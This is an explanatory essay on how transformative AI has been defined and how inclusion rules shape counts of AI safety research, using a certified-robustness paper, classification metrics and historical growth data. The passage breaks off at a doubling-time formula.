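# How to define transformative AI and decide what counts as AI safety research

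## Who needs these definitions, and the basic terms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. AI safety research is, roughly, research on keeping AI systems from doing harm. Donors, government bodies and scholars have tried to count AI safety papers, and some have counted only those on the safety of transformative AI. Every such count needs an inclusion rule, which is a set of written criteria for which papers to count. People who apply different rules to the same papers can describe the field quite differently.

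A paper about image recognition shows how hard the decision can be. Image classifiers, the programs that sort photographs into categories, do well on ordinary pictures. But an attacker can usually alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the classifier then gives a wrong answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a way to rule out such "adversarial" alterations up to a certain size. Take any classifier, add random noise to the picture many times over, and note which class comes up most often. That class is the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the top class comes up with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then no alteration smaller than R can change the answer:

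R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. An alteration of size 1.0 could, for example, shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling, and the guarantee therefore holds with very high probability. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their method certified correct answers on 49% of test pictures against every alteration smaller than 0.5.

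Informed people disagree about whether this is AI safety research. It protects a system against a failure that somebody could cause on purpose, and it does so with a proof. But computer scientists had been working on adversarial pictures for years, and neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions any AI more advanced than an image classifier. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, lists work on adversarial inputs among its safety topics. Riedel and Deibel, who released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI in 2020, added the paper only after a reader asked for it, and Riedel guessed that they would remove it at the next review because its motivation was too near-term.

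### Who needs an answer

Riedel and Deibel built their database partly to help donors compare organisations. If a donor compares them by citations, a handful of borderline papers can reorder the whole list. One reader pointed out that the database lacked a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks that would have topped the 2019 citation ranking by a wide margin. Riedel and Deibel had warned that the top of the ranking depends heavily on the criteria.

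Governments want to know how much of their research money goes to safety. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, considers mapping publicly funded AI research very important for policymakers. In the United States, NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report* sorts federal AI research by strategy. One strategy covers the safety and security of AI systems, and another covers "fundamental and responsible" research, so the image-classifier proof could plausibly fall under either.

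The choice of categories can change the totals considerably. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* found that the National Science Foundation's programmes specifically for trustworthy AI were worth about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of its nearly $800 million for AI research. It also estimated, from the titles and abstracts of 500 grants from the foundation's computing directorate, that 10 to 15% of that directorate's AI funding went to trustworthy AI. Robustness, the category that would include Cohen and colleagues' work, accounted for about 6 percentage points of this. An official who considered robustness ordinary engineering would cut the estimate roughly in half.

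Scholars who review the literature must also decide what counts as AI safety research, though with less money at stake. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 tests for AI systems, counts any effort to reduce immediate or long-term harms from AI as safety, explicitly including ethics and adversarial robustness. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which draws on 69,344 papers from ten conferences, measures safety and ethics separately and compares them. A paper on biased hiring software counts as safety research in the first study but might well count as ethics research in the second.

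Journals have to decide one manuscript at a time. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026 with Riedel as one of its two managing editors, wants work that helps people design a superintelligent AI aligned with human values. It rejects attack and defence results that do not engage with theory. The image-classifier paper would probably pass that test, since its central theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, but an editor might not see how work on photographs helps people design a superintelligence. A journal can be this strict because authors can publish elsewhere, but a ministry that applied the same standard would under-report its spending on safety research.

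### Safety, capabilities and alignment

"AI safety" can refer narrowly to preventing catastrophes from very advanced AI, or more broadly to preventing present harms such as bias as well. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that the broader usage was spreading, which some people in the field criticized and others praised. Definitions also differ on whether policy research counts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers only technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and excludes policy research. Riedel and Deibel include policy research under the name "meta safety".

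Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more things, or to do them better. Its boundary with safety research is blurry because a system that fails less often is also a better system. The Emerging Technology Observatory excludes general gains in accuracy from safety research, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness. Cohen and colleagues' results fall fairly clearly on the safety side, since their method increases robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. When they tuned it to resist alterations of size 3.0 instead of 0.5, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% to 44%.

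Alignment is harder to define. Song and colleagues use the word for creating or modifying AI so that it meets "intended behaviour, goals, and values". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align. Some mean a system's ability to carry out particular tasks as its developers intend, which reduces alignment to better task performance and makes it hard to distinguish from capabilities research. Riedel and co-editor Dan MacKinlay conceded in *An Alignment Journal*, their first announcement of the new journal, that the label is broad and contested. One commenter thought "theoretical AI safety" would describe the journal's scope better, because an AI system might be harmless for reasons unrelated to sharing human values.

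### Definitions by ability and by effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with a range of abilities about as broad as a human's. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define AGI as AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring these with the test batteries psychologists use on people, giving a score from 0 to 100%. A system could meet the first standard well before the second.

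Superintelligence, or ASI, is more capable than AGI. Song and colleagues use the term for AI that can do any cognitive work at a level far beyond humans. Genewein and colleagues describe it more concretely as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010.

All of these definitions concern what a system can do, whereas "transformative AI" refers to what AI does to the world, as the reference page on the online forum LessWrong explains. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger, though his longer definition also counts some systems as transformative because of their abilities.

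AI could meet either kind of definition without meeting the other. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. The world would then have AGI but not transformative AI. Conversely, Karnofsky's longer definition mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons as technologies that might cause a large enough transition, and neither obviously needs a machine with the full range of human abilities.

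Falling prices can also change AI's effects on society without any change in its abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. If the best systems stopped improving tomorrow, a test of their abilities would give the same result throughout those eight years, but their effects on society could grow enormously as millions of people became able to afford work that only a few institutions can buy now. A laboratory can also test a system's abilities before releasing it, whereas the effects come afterwards and are mixed with those of other causes.

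### What a bibliographic record contains

People who count papers rarely read them in full. They work mostly from bibliometric data, which consists of each paper's title, abstract, authors, affiliations, venue, year and references, and the number of later papers that cite it. The record for the image-classifier paper lists three authors, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Bosch Center for AI, and the proceedings of a 2019 machine learning conference. The abstract contains the word "adversarial" but not "safety". The keyword search in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* includes "adversarial", so it would find the paper, while a search for "safety" alone would miss it.

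*Whose Safety?* had to drop 54 papers that lacked a usable abstract, a trivial loss in a collection of that size. The records also have no field for why researchers did the work, which is a much more serious gap for a rule that depends on motivation. Citation counts are easy to obtain but can be easily misread, because they measure attention and, as *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) points out, also reflect the size of a field and its citation habits.

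### Precision, recall and macro-averaged F1

Anyone who sorts papers by keyword or by machine needs to know how good the sorting is. In an invented set of 100 papers, a careful reader applies a narrow inclusion rule and finds 20 safety papers. A program selects 25 papers, 15 of which are among the reader's 20.

Precision is the share of selected papers that are relevant, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the program selected, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Which matters more depends on how the results will be used. The Federation of American Scientists favored recall when it searched for grants and accepted many irrelevant results, because people would read a sample and remove the irrelevant ones. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which was training a program to do the sorting, kept only rules of thumb with at least 74% precision.

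F1 combines the two numbers in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the 25 selected papers is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. This keeps a program from scoring well just by selecting every paper. Selecting all 100 would give perfect recall and 20% precision, which have an ordinary average of 0.60 but an F1 of only 0.33.

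Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The program left 75 papers unselected, and 70 of them were among the 80 that were not safety papers. For the "not safety" class, precision is therefore 93%, recall is 88% and F1 is 0.90. Averaging this with the safety class's F1 of 0.67 gives 0.78. Because each class has equal weight, a program cannot score well by ignoring the smaller one. If it labelled every paper "not safety", it would be right 80 times out of 100, but its macro-averaged F1 would be 0.44.

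All these scores assume that the reader chose the right 20 papers. Suppose the program's ten "mistakes" were robustness papers like Cohen and colleagues', and a second reader, with a broader rule, counts those ten as safety research but otherwise agrees with the first.

| Inclusion rule | Papers that belong | Precision | Recall | F1, safety papers | F1, other papers | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
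| Narrow | 20 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Broad | 30 | 100% | 83% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The program selected the same 25 papers both times, but the score rose from mediocre to excellent because the second reader had a different idea of what safety research is.

### How one definition depends on the other

An inclusion rule that contains the words "safety of transformative AI" is ambiguous wherever "transformative" is. Two people can both accept Karnofsky's definition and agree about everything in Cohen and colleagues' paper, but disagree about whether to include it. Someone who thinks that autonomous weapons with machine vision could drive a change on the scale of the industrial revolution will see the paper's proof that a classifier resists tampering as quite directly relevant to the safety of transformative AI. Someone who expects such a change only from AI that can replace human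 scientists will see little connection.

What counts as safety research also depends on when transformative AI is judged to have begun. If historians eventually conclude that the language models of the 2020s began a transition of the required size, then much of the work on making those models reliable was research on the safety of transformative AI, at least under a rule that classifies research by subject matter. Including that existing work would make the field several times larger.

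A rule can avoid the word "safety", but it will then use other words that need interpreting. The Emerging Technology Observatory's definition refers to a system's "intended functions" and "adverse side effects", and its staff have to infer the intentions because developers often do not state them. Even "AI" has no universally agreed bibliometric definition, according to a 2021 comparison of search strategies cited in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*. The strategies differed greatly in the number and kind of papers they returned.

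## Choosing a definition of transformative AI

Much of the later writing on transformative AI quotes Karnofsky's 2016 definition. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was then about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and had to say which kind of AI it meant. Its staff still use the term, for example in *Help Us Find Founders for New AI Safety Projects*, a call for new projects that describes the AI work it has funded over ten years as "AI safety / navigating transformative AI". Other researchers have used the term for AI that causes smaller changes, AI that meets stricter conditions, and AI that has not yet changed anything.

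### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short definition and a detailed one. By the short definition, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He admitted that this leaves a great deal of room for judgement. The detailed definition therefore lists three kinds of AI, any one of which is enough:

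- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing another technology, provided that people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- AI systems that could do, without human help and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or for over 50% of total world wages, or both.
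- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology with AI at its centre, once it is advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition on that scale.

Only the item about paid work doesn't use the comparison with history. The items about science and AI-centred technology repeat it, so anyone unsure what the short definition means will also be unsure what these two items mean.

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, points out a weakness in milestones such as "AI can do 80% of human tasks", because automation itself changes which tasks humans do. By their estimate, machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1800. Karnofsky's paid-work item avoids this problem by specifying work as it was in 2016. The 1800 example also gives some reason to think that he set the threshold at about the right level, since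 machines passed the halfway mark for the work of 1800 during industrialisation.

The choice between counting jobs and counting wages can change which systems qualify as transformative. In a hypothetical world of 1,000 workers, 300 do office work for $50,000 a year and 700 do farm and manual work for $10,000. Office workers hold 30% of the jobs but earn 68% of the wages. Software that could do all the office work but no farm or manual work would therefore meet the wage threshold but not the job threshold. It would still count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition, which joins the two thresholds with "and/or".

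Karnofsky thought that anything on the detailed list would quite likely meet the short definition too, but neither definition strictly implies the other. If governments banned AI from paid work, a system able to do most of it would meet the detailed definition without causing any transition. Conversely, AI that only ever worked alongside human scientists might speed them up enough to bring about a new industrial revolution. It would then meet the short definition but fail the detailed list's item about science, which requires an ability to work unaided. Karnofsky included this requirement to draw a clear line between systems that meet it and the AI of 2016, though he expected that people and machines might well make faster progress together.

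### Why a funder wanted a broader term than AGI

Open Philanthropy judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, and it was willing to back work that was unlikely to succeed if the success would be large enough. In American policy, it had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. To judge larger effects, Karnofsky suggested asking whether a development in the cause could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought the answer was usually no, but he considered AI an exception. The agricultural and industrial revolutions, he reasoned, came largely from new technologies and ideas that people developed by applying their intelligence, and machines might supply more intelligence.

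Karnofsky was asking about AI's consequences, but most existing terms described its abilities. He compared transformative AI with AGI, superintelligence and "high-level machine intelligence", which means a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A system that met any of these definitions could probably do most paid work, and so would probably be transformative. But a system could meet none of them and still be transformative because it was extraordinarily good at a few important things. One of his examples was AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, but is otherwise unremarkable. Another was AI that interprets surveillance data so cheaply that a state can watch everybody, although he added that whether this counted would depend on what happened as a result.

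Karnofsky wanted such cases included because their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. He also wanted them included because his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years depended on there being many routes to it, some of which did not require machines to copy most of what a brain does.

Widening the category can only raise the probability that something in it will arrive, so the forecast became easier to defend but less informative. A grantmaker who accepts the 10% cannot tell from it whether to prepare for automated scientists or permanent police states, and research that would help with one may be useless for the other.

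### How large a change

Three years later, the funder's staff had found that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, blamed this partly on the popularity of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution", a similar-sounding phrase that people typically use for a much smaller change. The phrase implies that there have already been three industrial revolutions, but Muehlhauser argued that the first was far larger than its supposed successors.

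Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution exceeded anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. By this standard, AI that mattered as much as the Second World War would not be transformative. Muehlhauser left out the agricultural revolution, most of which happened before recorded history, so the chart shows the size of only one of the two revolutions in the definition.

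The clarification settles what Open Philanthropy meant. It could not stop others from using the word differently, and several already had.

### Rival definitions from 2018 and 2019

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda on the politics and institutions around AI, defined transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Any one of the three is enough, so AI that made dictatorships much harder to overthrow would count even if it didn't change anyone's income.

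Dafoe deliberately set a lower bar than Karnofsky. In a footnote, he placed his usage between the mundane reorganisation of industries and changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he proposed calling "revolutionary impacts". He acknowledged that a broad concept lets researchers take part in the wider discussion of AI, most of which is not about revolutions, but may also distract them from the impacts that matter most. He seems to have chosen the broad concept both for its breadth and because large changes can have small beginnings. He wrote that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

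Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, used the term differently, to describe a level of ability regardless of its effect on society. He placed AI on a scale that runs from programs that do a single task, such as the Go program AlphaGo, to superintelligence. Transformative AI lies in between, perhaps closer to general intelligence than to AlphaGo. A robot that could both cook and prepare tax returns would presumably qualify even if nobody used it. A superintelligence would not qualify, because it lies beyond the upper limit, although it would be one of the clearest candidates under Karnofsky's definition. The looseness did little harm in Horowitz's article, which is about the military uses of narrow AI and mentions transformative AI only to set it aside.

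In a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Zhang and Dafoe also used the industrial revolution as a benchmark, describing advanced systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound". The scale of impact is close to that in Karnofsky's definition, but "may" is a weaker requirement than "precipitates". This was the second definition Dafoe had published in about a year, and it set a higher threshold than the first.

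In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) compared these four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They asked what makes a change in welfare "radical", and what exactly lies between playing a video game and superintelligence. They thought the two definitions that mention the industrial revolution were more specific, but still did not explain what would make another change comparable to it.

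### Three levels of transformation

To fix this, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separated the properties that make a change transformative. They considered one property, *practical irreversibility*, essential at every level. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Societies can reach that point by coming to depend on a technology. Abolishing electricity now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade rely on it. A technology can also permanently change incentives, as nuclear weapons did for war between great powers.

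Changes also vary in *breadth*, the number of aspects of life they affect, and *extremity*, how large they are for their time. Electricity changed almost everything people do, while nuclear technology mostly affected warfare and energy. On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's reading of economic history, neither changed the basic measures of human well-being as drastically as the industrial revolution did. Combining the properties gives three levels.

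| Level | Change that the AI could cause | Historical analogue | Possible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools, or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Larger language models, or systems that learn to make decisions from recorded data |
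| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

AI at the middle level would be analogous to general-purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and eventually spread widely, with many uses and many side benefits for other industries. One sign that AI had reached this level would be a rise in productivity throughout the economy.

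The scheme is clearer than any earlier one, but irreversibility is an awkward criterion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has persisted for about 140 years although better layouts probably exist. QWERTY is hard to reverse but not very important, and the definition of the narrow level sets no minimum size of change that would exclude it. The criterion also excludes some serious harms. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left racial and gender bias in AI systems out of their framework because they considered such bias reversible to a significant degree, given the progress societies have made against it. An inclusion rule for safety research that used their criterion would reject a paper on biased hiring software however much harm the software did.

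Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also assumed, for convenience, that broader changes tend to be more extreme. Weapons are the obvious problem for this assumption. A drone swarm counts as narrow while its effects stay within warfare, but a great-power war fought with such weapons could affect everybody. They concede this when they discuss possible objections.

The names also cause a more practical problem. The middle level, modeled on electricity, is called "transformative AI", but Karnofsky's threshold corresponds to the top level, "radically transformative AI". Two forecasters can therefore agree that transformative AI is likely within ten years when one expects something like electric light and the other expects something like the end of farming as most people's occupation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that AI would reach their middle level within a decade, and they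 noted that many people considered the radical level to be centuries away or impossible. A reader who assumed their forecast used Karnofsky's definition would think they had made a far bolder claim than they did.

### Testing the analogy with the two revolutions

Karnofsky's wording assumes that people can trace a transition to a technology. Historians have trouble doing this even for the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology has ever caused a change of that size. They describe a tradition in economic history that divides the period since 1770 into five transformations, each with its own cluster of technologies, from coal and steam power to computers and telecommunications. The first two make up what most people call the first industrial revolution. Elsewhere in their paper, though, they write that the agricultural and industrial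 revolutions each seem to have started with one critical technology: the domestication of plants for the first and steam power for the second.

Both statements can be true if one technology starts a transition and many others carry it through. But then anyone defining transformative AI has to decide which role AI must play. AI might fill either role, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone regard it as an underlying method that produces a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robots that learn. Future historians could also divide the credit among AI, cheap energy and better robot hands. Karnofsky's item about science would leave the matter to their opinion, because it refers to a technology that people come to credit widely.

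The revolutions were also slow. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date Britain's industrial revolution from the middle of the 18th century to the middle of the 19th, so few people who saw it begin can have seen it end. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, stresses that it came in waves and that politics and scarce resources held it back. He also reviews other upheavals, including writing, the printing press, the Black Death and the internet, and concludes that societies absorbed them all into new institutions. He expects AI's typical effects to follow this pattern, but its worst effects may not, and he thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison for those. His industrial analogy is unclear about scale, however, because he counts electrification as part of the Industrial Revolution and also calls AI a general-purpose technology like electrification. He could expect a change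 the size of electricity or one several times larger.

The pace of change under steam may be a poor guide to AI. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) ranks AI as the third great transformation, after the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but argues that AI automates thinking, whereas the steam engine automated physical work. AI can therefore spread quickly and enter any field that handles information, which now includes nearly every field. The paper describes this cognitive revolution in the present tense. By that usage, transformative AI is already here, whereas *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes Karnofsky's definition and states that no such transformation has occurred yet.

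People also use the analogy as evidence that a third revolution is coming, but it is weaker for that purpose. Karnofsky argued that nobody should dismiss another such transition as unprecedented, because two have happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. That is fair, but two cases can show only that another is possible. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) counters such hopes with evidence that new ideas are becoming more expensive to find in agriculture, cancer research and computer chips. It also notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his own estimate of AI's impact to ten years. The trend in research costs comes from research done by humans, so it does not settle what automated research would achieve. The objection also concerns only forecasts, so a person can still use the industrial revolution as a measure of size without expecting another one.

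### Potential and actual transformation

Most of these definitions contain "could", "may" or "potential". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deliberately put "potential" into every level because nobody can be certain in advance how a given type of AI will affect society.

Muehlhauser used a footnote to illustrate how long a technology's potential can precede its effects. He suggested that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had not happened yet. He thought AI might likewise "lock in" a transition decades before people felt its full effects. An observer in 1810 would have found little change in living standards across the world, and would have needed remarkable foresight to correctly identify the steam engine's potential.

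Even people close to an invention can lack that foresight. Dafoe recalls that after Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, about ten years passed before a convincing demonstration brought in a major funder. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew.

A technology's potential also depends on who has it. The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and, as Horowitz recounts, at first saw it as a base for planes that would spot for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Inspecting the ship alone would not have revealed this difference, so the example counts against definitions based only on what a system can do, including Horowitz's own.

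Karnofsky's verb "precipitates" falls somewhere in the middle. It means setting off a transition, which can happen long before the transition is complete, but the transition must follow.

### Definitions in economics

Economists have often defined transformative AI by something they can model rather than by comparison with history. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek began from two patterns in industrialised countries. Output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate, and the share of income that goes to workers has stayed fairly stable. AI would be transformative if it broke either pattern. This definition sets no minimum size for the change, so a slow fall in the workers' share might qualify even if growth never changed. A newer abstract of the paper starts from AI that can automate essentially all work, and treats faster growth and a lower workers' share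 as predicted results of automating production rather than as the definition of transformative AI.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and the risk of human extinction, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also define transformative AI as full automation. In both, it lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, without help, so it would replace all human labour if people put it to use. *Redistributive Policies* then quotes Karnofsky's short definition as if it were equivalent, but Karnofsky required much less. His criterion for paid work covers roughly half of the work people did in 2016, at about the same cost as human workers, and an AI that failed it could still qualify through science or surveillance.

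The gap affects how to read the paper's results. *Redistributive Policies* compares policies in three situations: AI is only a tool, AI fully automates some essential tasks, or AI fully automates all of them. Only the third counts as transformative AI in the paper. By Karnofsky's detailed definition, the second might also count, if the automated tasks accounted for more than half of the world's wages.

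*The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges that the exact definition "may be somewhat fuzzy". It also distinguishes AI's abilities from its economic effects, a distinction many writers don't make. It notes that some people argue AGI has already arrived, but that the transformative economic impacts are still to come.

Economists' definitions came to include speed partly by accident. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute to Karnofsky a definition in which the transition is as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions but takes much less time. Karnofsky's definitions don't require speed. He said only, when explaining them, that very capable AI might transform the economy "possibly quickly". Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list rival benchmarks, which range from AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs to AI that can turn $10,000 into $1 million. They doubt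 that any one of their economic indicators would have a sharp threshold for transformative AI.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine large questions for economists, including growth, the distribution of income and the transition itself. According to a blog summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper defines transformative AI as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Because the definition depends on a growth rate, a vast but very gradual change would not qualify. The threshold is inexact, because "at least 3 to 5 times" leaves open whether a fourfold increase is enough. Anyone who adopts the definition also has to say how long the faster growth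 must last.

The same three economists used yet another definition for a conference they organised at Stanford in September 2025. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they told contributors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It means millions of systems that match or surpass the world's brightest minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This definition doesn't require society to change quickly. One contributor, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulation and the time people take to adopt the results would hold up the effects of even unlimited machine intelligence. If he is right, the world could have transformative AI in the conference's sense for years before it reached the growth rate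 that the organisers' own paper requires.

### What a definer has to choose

The table shows how far the main definitions diverge by applying them to four invented cases. Some verdicts are debatable, especially those marked "probably".

| Case | Karnofsky, short | Karnofsky, detailed | Dafoe | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Productivity growth (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Full automation (*The Economics of p(doom)*) |
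|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance makes several dictatorships permanent and changes little else | No | No | Yes | Narrowly transformative | No | No |
| AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, with effects of similar size | No | No | Probably | Transformative | Probably not | No |
| AI could do all paid work better than people, but every government bans it | No | Yes | Yes | Radically transformative | No | Yes |
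| AI changes civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did, but over 300 years, and people remain better at some work | Yes | Probably | Yes | Radically transformative | Probably not | No |

The ban on AI labour shows how definitions by effect differ from definitions by ability. Abilities are easier to test in advance, but a funder who cares about consequences will want to include a narrow system that transforms society. No list of abilities is likely to anticipate every such system. Karnofsky's detailed definition uses both effects and abilities, which makes it inclusive but rather untidy.

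Whether to define transformative AI by its actual or potential effects depends largely on the definition's purpose. A historian can wait to see what effects AI has, but a rule for deciding which papers count as research on the safety of transformative AI more or less has to refer to potential effects. Safety research is most useful before the transition, and a rule that required an actual transition would leave the category empty until then. The rule should also state whose judgement of potential applies, because informed people disagree widely about what AI will do.

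Several thresholds preserve more information than one. If a reader sorts systems into Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels, someone else can later merge the levels, but nobody can recover them from a plain yes or no. However, each extra threshold is another thing people can disagree about. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a grant falls within a programme, one threshold is probably better, provided that the definer names the size of change, so that readers don't confuse "transformative on the scale of electricity" with "transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution".

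If a definition has no time limit, it is very hard to show that a system doesn't meet it, because any AI system now in use might have begun a transition that takes three centuries. A time limit removes this problem but needs a starting point and a length, and both are somewhat arbitrary. If the limit were fifty years from a technology's first commercial use, steam power would probably have failed the test, even though the definition takes the industrial revolution as its standard.

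## Testing whether AI has become transformative

Judging whether AI's effects have matched those of the industrial revolution requires measuring both on the same scale. Historical data make this possible for the industrial revolution, but good data on AI's effects may arrive decades late. Forecasters have therefore mostly watched for a jump in economic growth or estimated how much human work AI could do.

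### How large the industrial revolution was

Muehlhauser explained Open Philanthropy's definition with a chart from his earlier study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017). In it, he looked for measures of human well-being with usable estimates going back to 1000 BCE. He found none for happiness or social trust, and settled on income per person, extreme poverty, life expectancy, energy use, military power and the share of people living in a democracy. He used military power as a stand-in for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs around the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and because historians have recorded wars unusually well.

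World income per person, in 1990 prices, stayed between about $90 and $200 a year from ancient times until 1800. It reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy had probably changed by only about 5 years over earlier recorded history, and then rose by about 36. In 1800 nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty, and fewer than 1% of people lived in a democracy. Energy use and military power also rose steeply soon after 1800, although those estimates cover only the leading regions of East and West.

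Muehlhauser estimated that a universal cure for cancer would add about 2.8 years to American life expectancy and less elsewhere, so an AI system that only cured cancer would fall far short of being transformative. Even the Black Death, which he estimated killed nearly 10% of the world's population, left no lasting bend in the curves. He guessed, somewhat arbitrarily, that he would start to worry seriously about a transformation for the worse if a catastrophe killed 15% of humanity within three decades. He added that a worldwide dictatorship might qualify with far fewer deaths, so death tolls alone would be a poor test of harmful transformation.

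A transformation would show up late on the chart. Muehlhauser dates the industrial revolution to roughly 1760–1830, but many of the curves bent between 1800 and 1880. He also assumed for convenience that industrialisation caused the bends, though he called this "quite plausibly wrong". If the cause is still in doubt after two centuries, economists are unlikely to agree within a few years of a change on how much of it was due to AI.

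The agricultural revolution, which the chart omits, is even harder to use as a standard because the data are so limited, and much of the evidence comes from skeletons. In many regions the first farmers were shorter than the foragers before them, with worse teeth and more signs of disease. Farming fed more people from the same land, but for a long time the population grew with the food supply, so each person was no better off. A test based on living standards would probably have missed the agricultural revolution, one of the two events in Karnofsky's definition, for thousands of years. Total population or total output would have been a better measure.

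### Tests based on growth

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, began with the usual comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions but wanted something more specific. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she counts software as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster. Her colleague Tom Davidson used a similar threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. His summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), puts the usual rate since 1900 at about 3%.

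If output grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years it takes to double is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

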